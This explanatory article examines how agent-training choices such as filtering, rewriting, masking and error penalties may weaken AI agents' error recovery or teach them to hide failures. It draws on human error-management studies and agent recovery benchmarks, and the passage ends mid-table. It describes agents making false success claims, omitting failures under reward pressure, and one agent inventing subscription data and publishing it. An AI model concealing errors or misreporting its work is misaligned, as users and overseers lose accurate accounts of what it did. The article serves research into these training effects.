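# Does Penalizing Recoverable Mistakes Weaken AI Agents' Error Recovery or Encourage Concealment?

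## Recoverable mistakes and the ways training can count against them

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hours. Agents write software, analyse data and handle office work. On long tasks, they often make a mistake, notice it and fix it.

Developers who train new models on records of agents' work must decide how to handle the mistakes in them. They can discard the record, edit out the mistake, keep it as context without training the model to copy it, or penalize it. These options all seem reasonable for reducing errors, but they could have side effects. An agent that has seen only flawless work may not know how to recover when something goes wrong, and an agent that loses reward whenever an error is detected may learn to hide its errors. Psychologists have found that people who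 practise making and handling errors adapt better to new tasks, which is part of why some people suspect that error-free training could make agents less adaptable too.

### One run, from instruction to report

*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that work through a command line. It describes a loop in which commands change the state of the machine and the text that comes back (outputs, error messages, logs, test results) shapes the next command. The full record of one run, from the user's instructions to the agent's final report, is called a trajectory. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) represents each turn as a triple (r, c, o), where r is the agent's reasoning, c is the code it runs and o is what the computer returns. Each new triple joins the history, and the model's next turn depends on all of it. An error therefore stays in view for the rest of the run,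 which makes recovery possible. Xu and colleagues regard these retained errors as contamination, though, because failed code and long error messages take up room and can mislead the model.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a plotting library to a project and get the project's tests to pass. The agent tries to install the newest release, but the installer stops with an error because that release conflicts with another library the project needs. The agent reads the error message, pins the version (asks for a particular older release by number) and tries again. The installation works, and the agent runs the tests, which pass. It then reports that the first installation failed on a version conflict, that an older release fixed it, and that all tests now pass. The first command was a mistake and not just bad luck, because the right release was listed in the project's notes, which the agent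 had not opened.

### Which mistakes are recoverable

A mistake is recoverable if the agent can still complete the task correctly after making it. It is also self-corrected if the agent fixes it in the same run.

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines "recoverable errors" to help select runs of a data-analysis agent for training. It excludes runs in which more than half of the pieces of code failed, but keeps a small fraction with recoverable errors so that the training data does not consist only of flawless runs. These errors are localized mistakes in intermediate steps that leave the structure of the run and its final answer intact, and that later steps correct or safely bypass. Strictly, this definition covers only self-corrected mistakes, since it requires that the repair has already happened.

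A mistyped command is easy to recover from. The computer returns a "command not found" error, nothing has changed, and the agent can retype the command. A failed installation is also recoverable, as long as the installer left nothing half-finished.

A deleted file with a backup is a harder case. Restoring a current backup leaves no harm, but restoring one that is a day old loses a day's work, even though the tests may pass and the final answer may look fine. The agent could also "bypass" the loss by writing a new file that passes the tests. Whether that is safe depends on what the user kept in the old file.

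An agent that emails the wrong person can resend the message to the right address and complete the task as stated. On a literal reading, only the word "safely" excludes this case from the definition. It should be excluded, because a stranger has read the message and no later step changes that. Jin and colleagues did not have to settle such cases, because their instructions forbade the agent to write or delete files, run shell commands or use the network. A mistake in that setting has little effect outside the run. When an agent has access to a mailbox, someone has to ask whether anyone can undo the damage, as well as whether the agent can still finish the task. If no one can undo it, most of the reason for tolerating the mistake in training is gone.

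### How a model learns from a run

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the actions in example trajectories, which often come from a stronger model, the teacher. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) gives the objective for a software agent:

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y_t | h_t) ]

Here h_t is the history before turn t, y_t is the teacher's response at that turn, and π_θ(y_t | h_t) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, would give the same response. Training lowers L and so makes the teacher's responses more likely. Every response the developer leaves in becomes a target, whether good or bad, so the careless installation command counts as much as the corrected one. A careful developer excludes the installer's error message from the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, sets the loss to zero on all text from the user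 or the environment. Otherwise the agent would learn to make up the output of its tools.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the developer scores the attempts, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalized behaviour less likely. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the task ended in success, or in the example, whether the tests pass.

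One common method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. In the version that Xu and colleagues set out, attempt i with reward R_i has the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of what the model wrote in that attempt, and a negative one pushes it down. Here are four imaginary attempts at the installation task. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

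| Attempt | What the agent did | What it reported | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installation failed; pinned the version; tests passed | First installation failed, now fixed | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Read the notes; pinned the version at once; tests passed | All tests pass | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Installation failed; forced it through; tests failed | This did not work | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Installation failed; forced it through; tests failed | All tests pass | 0 | −1 |

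These rewards look wrong in two ways. In attempt 1, the careless command gets the same +1 as the repair. Xu and colleagues' main complaint against outcome rewards is that they reinforce a faulty action and its correction equally. Also, the honest "this did not work" in attempt 3 gets the same −1 as the false claim in attempt 4.

The first worry is weaker than it looks, because the careless command also occurs in attempts 3 and 4, where it gets −1 each time, so training discourages it across the group as a whole. Over enough attempts, training makes a step less likely if it lowers the chance of success, and pushes a harmless step about equally in both directions. The signal is still noisy and learning is slow, which is a real problem for the small models that Xu and colleagues train.

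The second worry does not average out as neatly, because an honest report of failure occurs only in failed runs and so never gets a positive advantage, while "all tests pass" gets one in every successful run that contains it. This would not affect a model that perfectly distinguished failed tests from passed ones, since both sentences score the same after a failed test. A real model may not distinguish them perfectly and could learn to announce success in failed runs too, though experiments would need to test whether this happens.

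How strongly training reinforces or discourages an attempt also depends on how hard the task is. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the one failure has an advantage of about −1.73, against +0.58 for each success. An admission of failure is therefore penalized most on tasks that the model usually gets right. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

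### Five ways to treat the failed installation

The bluntest option is to drop the run, which developers call filtering. A filter for successful runs would keep this one because the tests passed, but a filter for error-free runs, like the expert runs in one arm of *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), an experiment on remote-sensing agents, would remove it. The model would then lose the demonstration of what to do when an installer reports a conflict, along with the careless command. It may still learn to avoid the mistake from other runs in which the teacher read the notes first. But it will eventually meet a conflict that no notes mention, and it will have no example to follow.

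Rewriting keeps the run but changes its history. Xu and colleagues do this during reinforcement learning to produce what they call a "counterfactual history of immediate success". When a piece of code fails, their procedure leaves the failure out of the record and gives the model up to three tries to correct it. Once a correction runs, a text-matching routine compares it with the failed code. If the similarity is 0.5 or more, the procedure treats the failure as a slip and replaces only the code, keeping the original reasoning. If the similarity is below 0.5, it also replaces the original reasoning with the reasoning that led to the correction.

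This rewriting is hard to object to for a typing slip, because the model could have typed the command correctly the first time. But the routine would also count the version conflict as a slip, because the failed and corrected commands differ by only a few characters. The record would then show an agent requesting exactly the right old release on its first try, without the error message that told it which release to request. A model trained on this record would practice naming version numbers instead of looking them up, which is the skill it needs. The agent also continues from the cleaned history, so when it writes its report, that history contains no failed installation for it to mention. Xu and colleagues recognize part of this problem. For one of their two models, they rewrote only 70% of trajectories to preserve its ability to debug.

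Masking keeps the faulty step in the context but excludes it from what the model is trained to imitate. In theory, this supports recovery better than any other treatment. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of a model named ROME, in which each turn k has a switch m_k. The switch is 0 if the turn triggered a tool error and 1 if it ran cleanly and matters to the task. The loss is the negative sum of m_k log π_θ(c_k | s_k) over the turns, divided by length, where c_k is the response and s_k is everything before it. A turn with m_k = 0 adds nothing to the loss but stays in the history of later turns. In the example, the model is trained to pin a version after reading a conflict message, but not to install blindly. Jin and colleagues do much the same by cutting runs into single-step examples, where an earlier error may appear in the history but never as the step to imitate.

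The weak point of masking is finding the errors. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches the terminal's output for error messages and masks the response that produced each one. It sensibly exempts errors that come from reproducing a bug or running test files, since a programmer reproducing a bug wants to see the failure. But the search misses mistakes that produce no error message. If the agent installed the wrong library and the installer reported no error, the model would learn to copy that step.

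A penalty goes further than a mask because it makes the faulty step less likely instead of just leaving it alone. Jin and colleagues apply a penalty in their reinforcement learning by basing part of the reward on the share of the agent's commands that run without error. If one of five commands in the installation run failed, that share would be 0.8 instead of 1. This part of the reward has a weight of 0.40, so the failure would reduce the reward by 0.08.

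Even a small penalty can affect more than the failed command, because in Jin and colleagues' set-up everything the agent wrote in a run shares a single advantage. The advantage formula also rescales the penalty. Suppose four runs do equally well in every other respect, but one contains the failed installation. The three clean runs each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth gets about −1.73, whether the penalty is 0.08 or ten times larger. Training then discourages everything in the fourth run, including the diagnosis, the pinned version and the honest report. Jin and colleagues' cap on total reward softens this effect, because a run that is perfect in everything else reaches the cap with or without the failed command. It is also unclear what the agent learns to do instead. It can raise its share of clean commands by reading the notes first, as the developer wants, but also by padding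 the run with commands that cannot fail or leaving uncertain things untried.

The last treatment applies only to the report. A grader, human or machine, might mark down any report that mentions a failure. If two runs use identical commands but only one reports the version conflict, that run earns a lower reward. The agent learns only to leave the conflict out, and the installation fails as often as before. A developer can create this incentive unintentionally by using a grader that prefers tidy reports.

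### What developers keep and what they throw away

In an August 2026 survey, Bin and colleagues find that existing collections of runs consist mostly of successful work on code repositories, while recoverable failures "remain underrepresented". Their examples include failed installations, version conflicts, decisions to undo a change, and unsuccessful repairs. They argue that such episodes show recovery more directly than the command that finally worked, and that keeping only successful runs can remove the interactions from which a model would learn to diagnose and adapt. They also note that outcome rewards do not capture the quality and safety of what the agent does along the way.

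This is an interpretation of the literature, not a count of mistakes in training sets. It also needs qualifying, because a filter for successful runs keeps every mistake the agent repaired before succeeding, including the version conflict. The filter discards runs in which the agent diagnosed a problem correctly but still failed, and *Terminal-World* (2026) suggests that failed runs tend to cover harder tasks.

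Some recent work filters more gently. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model review each run without telling it whether the task had succeeded. They instructed it to favour keeping a run if the agent recognizes an error and returns to valid work, or stops honestly at an obstacle it cannot clear. It was to reject runs that rely on leaked answers, tamper with the system's internal state or persistently ignore feedback. Of 3,070 runs, 2,852 remained, about 93%. Under these instructions, an isolated, unsupported claim of completion does not automatically disqualify a run. That is defensible, since the rest of the run may be instructive, but supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the claim along with its other responses unless the developer masks it.

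*ZGCM-1* (2026) keeps failed runs and labels them so that developers can train with or without them. Of the 11,653 runs retained from one teacher, 3,165 were failures. The evidence on which approach is better is mixed. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports higher scores without filtering, while *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports higher scores on harder tasks with filtering.

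### Fewer errors, or fewer reported errors

If the agents' reports mention fewer errors after one of these treatments, the desirable explanation is error avoidance. The agents may be making fewer errors, perhaps because they now open the notes before installing anything. The undesirable explanation is concealment, which occurs when an agent has the information to report an error but withholds or misreports it in response to the consequences of reporting it or the likelihood of discovery.

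Error recovery and failure disclosure can both change without affecting that count. Error recovery means noticing a mistake, finding its cause and repairing its effects. An agent can get worse at this while getting better at avoiding mistakes, because it rarely practises repair if it rarely errs in training. Failure disclosure means reporting that an attempt failed, and it can decline even if the agent's skill doesn't change.

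Concealment is the hardest of these to establish. An agent that reports success on a failed task has made a false success claim, whatever it knew, but it hasn't hidden anything if it never looked at the test output. Omissions are also ambiguous. If the agent in the example had written only that the tests pass with an older release of the library, a busy user might have appreciated the brevity. The same omission counts as concealment if the agent leaves out the failure because mentioning it would reduce its reward. To sort these cases, an evaluator needs ground truth, a record of what happened that does not depend on the agent's account. The installer's log would show whether there was an error to report, but not why the agent left it out.

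Penalizing recoverable mistakes may make agents err less, but it may also make them worse at repairing the errors that remain, or less likely to report them. These effects could all occur in the same agent, and a single error count would not distinguish them.

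## What error-tolerant training does for people

The worry about error-free training draws on human research into error management training, in which learners make many mistakes and are told that this is good. Psychologists have tested the method since the late 1980s. In most of the experiments, people learned to use software, so the tasks are fairly close to those of AI agents, though the learners are very different.

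### How the training works

When a class learns a presentation program through conventional, error-avoidant training, each learner follows written steps to the correct result, and in many versions a trainer corrects any slip at once. In error management training, the trainer explains the basic functions, sets a difficult task and leaves the learners to work out how to do it. Mistakes are almost inevitable, and the trainer tells the learners to expect them and repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" When someone gets stuck, the trainer urges them to think about what went wrong but gives no further help. Both groups then take the same test, without the encouragement.

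The method combines active exploration with explicit encouragement to make errors. Purely exploratory training leaves out the encouragement, so comparing the two shows what the encouragement adds.

Older theories of learning saw little value in errors. The psychologist Albert Bandura thought learners should be "spared the costs and pain of faulty effort". Defenders of error management training reply that people operate a machine using a mental model of how it works, and that they learn from errors where the model is wrong. Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008), give the example of a photocopier. Someone who understands how paper travels through the machine can clear a jam, while someone who has only memorized the buttons probably can't.

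### What the pooled experiments found

Keith and Frese combined 24 experiments with 2,183 participants. The experiments scored learners in different ways, so they converted each result to a common measure, Cohen's d:

d = (mean score with error management training − mean score with the other training) / standard deviation of scores

A d of 0 means the two groups did equally well on average, and a d of 1 means the error management group averaged one standard deviation higher. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.20 puts the average error management learner ahead of about 58% of the other group, and a d of 0.80 puts that learner ahead of about 79%. The overall d was 0.44, which puts that learner ahead of about 67%.

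| What Keith and Frese compared | d | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance during training | −0.15 | 4 | 505 |
| Performance on a test after training | 0.56 | 20 | 1,678 |
| Tasks similar to those in training | 0.20 | 13 | 1,647 |
| Tasks with a different structure | 0.80 | 11 | 536 |
| Against step-by-step training | 0.58 | 16 | 1,257 |
| Against exploration without encouragement | 0.19 | 13 | 1,158 |

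During training, the learners who heard that errors were welcome did no better than the others, and possibly a little worse. They did better on tests after training, and their advantage was four times as large on tasks structured differently from those they had practised (adaptive transfer) as on familiar tasks.

The 0.80 is probably too high. The studies behind it averaged only 49 participants, against 127 for the studies of similar tasks. Small studies give more erratic results, and researchers are less likely to publish the disappointing ones. Keith and Frese reduced this problem by tracking down unpublished work, which made up 11 of their 24 studies. But where a study had tests of differing difficulty, they counted only the hardest because their theory was mainly about hard tasks, and this choice favours the method.

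The separate contribution of encouragement is less certain than the table suggests. Keith and Frese used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and not for harm. On the more usual two-sided test, the 0.19 effect would have a p-value of about 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The 0.58 effect against step-by-step training reflects exploration and encouragement together. The gap between the two figures suggests that exploration accounts for most of the benefit, but this is only a rough guide because they come from partly different sets of experiments.

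Individual results ranged from 1.44 down to −0.73. The lowest came from an experiment on searching an electronic database, where learners with close guidance did much better. A database returns a list of records even for a poor query, so a beginner may not notice a mistake. Keith and Frese had predicted that error management training would work only where the task gives clear feedback. The average effect was larger with clear feedback (0.56) than without it (0.19), but the difference was not statistically significant.

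Every one of these comparisons was with some other kind of training, and no study followed people back to their jobs.

### One experiment up close

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training* (2005), Keith and Frese taught PowerPoint to 55 students, nearly all of them women training to be teachers. Everyone read a two-page manual and then spent half an hour reproducing printed slides while thinking aloud. Eighteen students followed written steps, seventeen received error management training, and twenty received that training along with prompts to ask themselves questions such as "What is my problem?" Students in the two error management groups each remarked about 21 times that something had gone wrong, compared with 9 times for those who followed written steps.

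All the students then reproduced three harder slides without help. The researchers divided this test into 64 subtasks and sorted them by whether they repeated something from training or needed a new function, such as inserting a bar chart. The groups did about equally well on the familiar subtasks, but the students with error management training did better on the new ones (d = 0.75). The extra prompts made no detectable difference.

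The advantage of error management training is statistically significant only after an adjustment for computer experience. The adjustment is reasonable because the students who followed written steps happened to already know more of the relevant computer functions. Still, the result is fragile because it depends on this adjustment and comes from just 55 people.

Keith and Frese also tested two possible mediators, or processes through which the training might work. These were emotion control, which means keeping attention on the task despite frustration and worry, and metacognition, which means planning, monitoring and evaluating one's own thinking. They measured emotion control with a questionnaire and metacognition by the share of metacognitive remarks in the recordings. Once they accounted for both, the type of training made no further difference to performance on the new subtasks.

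Both measures have weaknesses. The students filled in the questionnaire after the test, so those who knew they had done badly may have rated their composure lower, as Keith and Frese acknowledge. The metacognition measure has a problem they do not discuss. Nearly a third of the remarks from students with written steps were readings or repetitions of those steps, which automatically lowers the share of every other kind of remark.

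*Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, Keith's dissertation at the University of Giessen, reports a larger experiment with 110 students. The error-avoidant group did better during training, but the error management group did better on new tasks. Cognitive ability predicted performance on the new tasks only in the error-avoidant group, which suggests that error management training made ability matter less.

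An average effect can hide a lot of variation between people, and other researchers disagree about who benefits. Gully, Payne and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of error training and individual differences*, found that encouraging people to make errors helped those of high ability more than those of low ability. Carter and Beier (2010), in *The effectiveness of error management training with working-aged adults*, studied 161 adults with an average age of about 40 and found that instructions that welcomed errors helped older learners in highly structured training, especially those with higher ability.

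Brucher (2020), in *Making Errors and Visualizing Success*, tested whether mental rehearsal improves on error management training alone. All 135 students received error management training in photo editing. Some also spent three minutes imagining themselves doing the test task, while the rest played Tetris. Their average scores were 12.7 and 12.2 respectively (d = 0.09), a null result. This is evidence against adding mental rehearsal to the training, much as the 2005 experiment is evidence against adding extra prompts. It is not evidence against error management training itself, because every student received it.

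### Does the benefit come from handling errors?

The argument from people to agents depends on three premises: the benefit to people comes from handling errors, agents learn from errors by a comparable process, and deleting mistakes from an agent's training data resembles error-avoidant instruction. If all three hold, developers who delete mistakes are probably making their agents less adaptable.

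The meta-analysis cannot establish the first of these. People who explore make mistakes whether or not anyone praises them for their mistakes, so exploring could help them because of the mistakes or because they work things out for themselves.

Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024), in *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, tried to separate the two. They randomly assigned 212 trainee emergency doctors to learn to read head scans in one of three ways. One group saw each scan with an explanation of what to look for. The other two groups examined each scan and answered questions about it before reading the same explanation. One of these groups answered easy questions, such as whether there was any bleeding, and got 16% wrong. The other answered hard questions, such as what type of bleeding there was and where, and got 51% wrong.

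On scans unlike those in training, the group with hard questions scored 60.6%, the group with easy questions 45.2% and the group that only read explanations 40.9%. On familiar scans, all three scored about 74%. The easy-question group explored actively but made few errors, and it did not score significantly better than the reading group. This is good evidence that being active is not enough. The results are weaker evidence that making errors caused the improvement, because a hard question also makes people look more closely, including those who answer it correctly. Aliaga and colleagues estimate that errors explain 87% of the hard-question group's advantage over the easy-question group, but they assigned doctors to hard or easy questions, not to making errors. Only 150 of the doctors finished the test. More dropped out of the question groups than out of the reading group, though the two question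 groups lost similar shares.

Encouraging errors seems to matter less than letting people solve problems themselves. Lyons (2014), in *Examining the Impact of Error Encouragement on Training Outcomes*, had 121 students choose repairs for damaged spacesuits on an imaginary mission to Mars. The error-avoidant group read an expert's reasoning on each case and selected the expert's answer. The other two groups solved the cases themselves. One was told that errors were desirable, and the other was told to avoid errors but learn from any they made. On new problems, scored out of 60, the error-avoidant group averaged 26.0, the group told that errors were desirable averaged 31.9, and the group told to avoid errors but learn from them averaged 33.5. The difference between the last two groups was not significant.

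Lyons's other experiment found no benefit. Students stitched foam insulation around a pipe with a curved needle, and the three kinds of training produced no significant differences when the shape of the seam changed. According to the abstract, the "avoid but learn" version did worse, but the statistical tests do not support this. Nobody can learn to stitch without making errors, so even the error-avoidant group made errors, which an experimenter corrected. Many students in the other groups replaced one faulty technique with another because they couldn't tell what to change. Aliaga and colleagues mention a similar null result among veterinary students learning to analyse blood smears, who were told only whether each answer was right or wrong.

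So the first premise holds in a narrower form. People seem to benefit from working through errors when they can find out what went wrong, even if no one tells them that errors are good. Agents often have this feedback, as when an installer reports a version conflict rather than just a failure. When a command fails silently, they lack it, like the students with the needle.

### Do agents learn from errors in a comparable way?

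The slogans used in training people are meant to keep frustrated beginners calm, and fine-tuning a language model has no corresponding step. This may not matter much, because the evidence that controlling emotions helps is weak even in people. Lyons found no sign that emotion control explained the training's benefit, and Brucher cites a larger study in which it had no significant relationship with performance on new tasks.

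Metacognition carries over to agents more easily. An agent's reasoning can include a diagnosis of what went wrong, and training on runs that include such diagnoses makes the agent more likely to write one after an error message. The evidence in people is mixed, since Lyons found no mediating role for metacognition either. But the agent version doesn't depend on human psychology, only on a model getting better at what it practises.

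A student who opens the wrong menu usually becomes less likely to open it again, but supervised fine-tuning on a record of the same mistake makes a model more likely to repeat it, unless the developer masks that step. Human studies therefore support, at most, keeping the repairs in the training data, along with enough of the mistake to make sense of them. They give no reason to use the mistakes themselves as training targets.

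Supervised fine-tuning also uses mistakes from another source, usually a teacher model. People can learn from others' errors too. Keith and Frese describe an experiment in which firefighters studied accounts of real incidents. Those whose accounts included errors by the officer in charge later found more problems in new scenarios than those who read only success stories. This is the closest human parallel to keeping repaired mistakes in training data, and the result favours keeping them.

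People may learn even more from their own errors. Wong (2023), in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, asked students to write deliberately false statements about a scientific text and then correct them. They were later better at applying the ideas to a distant subject, for example from vaccines to forest management, than when they had spotted and corrected errors written by other students. Deliberate errors are unusual because the learner already knows the right answer. If the result still carried over to agents, they would learn recovery better from reinforcement learning, where they make their own mistakes, than from fine-tuning on a teacher's repairs. However, an outcome reward is less specific feedback than a student gets from seeing immediately which click went wrong.

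The learners also differ in experience. Most people in these experiments were beginners with the software or skill they were learning. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text before fine-tuning, and that text very likely includes many accounts of people fixing software problems. Removing repairs from the last stage of its training therefore takes away a smaller share of its experience than preventing errors takes from a beginner. Aliaga and colleagues found that hard questions helped first-year doctors most and senior doctors least, which fits the idea that experienced learners have less to gain. But the senior doctors also made fewer errors, so the questions may just have been too easy for them.

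### Is deleting mistakes like preventing them?

That depends on which treatment the developer uses. The table pairs some common choices with the most similar conditions in the human experiments.

| Agent training | Closest human training | Results in people on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on error-free runs | Copying an expert's answers; reading only success stories | Worse than training with errors |
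| Fine-tuning on runs with repaired mistakes | Reading accounts that include errors | Better than reading only success stories |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward | Exploring with no comment on errors | Slightly worse than exploring with encouragement |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors | Exploring with instructions to avoid errors | As good as encouragement (Lyons's spacesuit experiment) or better (Gully and colleagues) |

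Error-avoidant training most closely resembles fine-tuning on error-free runs. Lyons's error-avoidant group read an expert's reasoning and then gave the expert's answer, which is very like supervised fine-tuning. But an error-free run can contain more than a list of steps. It may show the teacher exploring without making a mistake, by reading documentation, checking a file before changing it or testing a guess safely. Filtering for successful runs is a poor match for error-avoidant training because it keeps runs with repaired mistakes.

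In the experiment by Gully and colleagues, shown in the last row of the table, people told to avoid errors while exploring outperformed those given error management training by about half a standard deviation. This result complicates the view that penalties must damage recovery, but an instruction is much milder than a penalty. The people in these experiments lost nothing when they made a mistake during practice, and in Lyons's version they were also told to learn from it. The experiments did not reproduce the situation of an agent whose reward falls with every failed command.

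The table leaves out rewriting and masking because neither has a good human counterpart. Rewriting is a bit like giving a student a worked solution that uses the right number without showing where it came from. Masking is more like a flying instructor putting the aircraft into a dive and then handing over the controls, so that the pupil practises only the recovery.

The human evidence therefore supports the prediction that an agent trained only on error-free runs should do about as well as one whose training included errors on tasks like those in its training, but worse on tasks with a different structure. A developer who tested it only on familiar tasks would miss the harm. The prediction is worth testing on agents, because people and agents learn too differently for the human results to replace that test.

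### Performance is not honesty

The experiments also don't show whether tolerating errors makes people more honest about them. The researchers scored scans, slides and stitches, and learners didn't have to report their mistakes. Keith and Frese found in their 2005 experiment that students with error management training felt less embarrassment and fear about their errors. Such students may well be more willing to admit mistakes, but the experiment did not test this.

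One observation by Lyons points the other way. In videos of the stitching practice, participants often backed the needle out after a bad stitch, which Lyons counted as cheating. Some did so right after being encouraged to make errors, and many who cheated said in the questionnaire that they were comfortable with making errors. Nobody was grading the practice, but Lyons attributes the cheating to a wish to look competent, which a few encouraging slogans evidently did not remove.

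Self-reports of errors cannot settle the matter either. In *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training* (2024), Hermida and Güss gave some participants a handout on 16 common decision-making errors, which was much less than full error management training. Participants then ran a simulated chocolate company or fought simulated forest fires. Those with the handout performed better in both simulations. They also reported fewer errors overall, although not in the firefighting simulation. They may have made fewer errors, or the handout may have made them reluctant to admit any. Their better performance favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second. The simulations logged every decision, so comparing each participant's log with their self-report could help distinguish the two explanations.

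## Whether agents trained only on clean runs can recover

The experiments on people suggest that agents trained only on error-free runs should manage familiar tasks but struggle with unfamiliar ones. Even without that evidence, there is reason to expect trouble, because an agent that makes a mistake lands in a situation that no clean run contains, so it has had no practice at getting out. In 2026, several research teams tested this directly on agents.

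### Noticing, locating and repairing a mistake

Researchers split error recovery into detection (noticing the mistake), localization (finding the step that caused it) and repair. In the installation example, the installer's message shows the agent that a mistake occurred and which step caused it, so the agent only has to repair it.

Other mistakes produce no error message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents that used models released in 2025. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder and didn't detect the mistake until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no project there.

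Another agent tried to create a shared folder with sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator's rights. It got the error "sudo: not found", which meant only that the program was missing. The agent recognized that something was wrong but mistakenly decided that it lacked permission, and built the folder somewhere else. This kind of misdiagnosis wastes steps. Among runs that could no longer succeed, 24% mainly went on to repair the wrong problem, and they accounted for 39% of all the wasted steps.

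Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered. A developer who kept only error-free runs from this collection would throw away most of the successes.

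### Why copying clean runs might fail

The theory behind this worry comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how badly the program's errors can compound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete mistake). In the situations that the expert gets into, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. Its expected total cost J then satisfies

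J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T is there because the learner can make a mistake at any of the T steps. The other is there because a mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the learner hasn't been trained on what to do and, in the worst case, gets every remaining step wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task itself, and the expert marks the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far and tries again. In this way it practises what to do after its own mistakes. If its error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, then

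J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If nothing can undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first. The theory therefore supports training on mistakes only where they are recoverable.

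The table shows how the extra cost grows when the learner slips on 1% of steps. The middle column shows a simple case in which the learner gets every step wrong after its first slip.

| Steps in the task | Bound for plain imitation (T²ε) | Expected mistakes if the learner never gets back | Bound if a slip costs the expert at most 2 (uTε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 2 |

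Doubling the task length doubles the values in the last column but more than triples those in the middle one. At 100 steps, the bound for plain imitation guarantees nothing, because the total for a 100-step run can never exceed 100.

These are worst cases, and practice on mistakes does not always help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee error that grows more slowly than the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the expert as it goes. This is consistent with the role of u, which can be as large as T.

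*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) makes explicit that the squared growth in error also depends on scoring every step. Agents often get a single score at the end instead. In that case the squared growth need not apply, but recovery can still matter a great deal. An agent with a 1% chance of a slip at each step has a 39.5% chance of slipping at least once in 50 steps, so it fails 39.5% of the time if every slip is fatal. If it fully repairs four out of five slips, it fails only 9.5% of the time.

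A language model's earlier training may also have included situations that are missing from the fine-tuning data. The bounds therefore explain why clean data could be a problem, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is one.

### How often agents recover

Agents repair many of their everyday errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents operating desktop programs and websites. The agents repaired 725 of the errors (52%) without help, and the median repair took two steps in desktop tasks and three on the web. In 172 of these cases, the agent got past the error without any sign of having recognized it.

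On desktop tasks where all three models studied made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44%.

Agents completed the task more often when they repaired every error. Of the 727 runs that contained an error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. This correlation is not good evidence that repair causes completion. Easy tasks make both more likely. Part of the correlation is also true by definition, since an error that makes a run fail can't count as repaired. And a run with only some of its errors repaired must contain at least two, so more had gone wrong in those runs.

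Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied much harder cases in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They had six agents attempt 184 long tasks, three times each, on a simulated personal computer with a bank, an email account, a calendar and other applications. When an agent failed a task all three times, they kept the attempt that had come closest to succeeding, which gave them 619 failures.

In one task, the agent had to collect the user's recurring bank charges, list the most expensive in a memo and write a social media post about them. The bank's website listed seven automatic payments, but the agent left the site at step 14 without opening any of them. It then made up four subscriptions with prices, saved them in the memo and, at step 64, published the post. To repair the run, the agent would have had to return to the bank's website for the real charges, then correct both the memo and the post.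 Even then, people might already have read the original post.

To turn these failures into a test called OS-RecoveryEval, human annotators looked for the root cause of each one, which they defined as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task could still have succeeded. They fixed any unrelated earlier slips in the record, so that each run contained exactly one error. Hu and colleagues then replayed each run to points 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the error and let the agent continue from each one. They skipped a point if the run was too short or the error had already become obvious, which left 2,250 starting states.

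The agent continued from each state three times, once with no hint, once with a warning that some earlier step contained an error, and once with the step, application and type of the error. The warning removes the need to detect the error, and the full hint also removes the need to locate it, so the agent only has to repair it.

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Noticed the error unaided | Recovered with no hint | Recovered with a warning | Recovered with the location |
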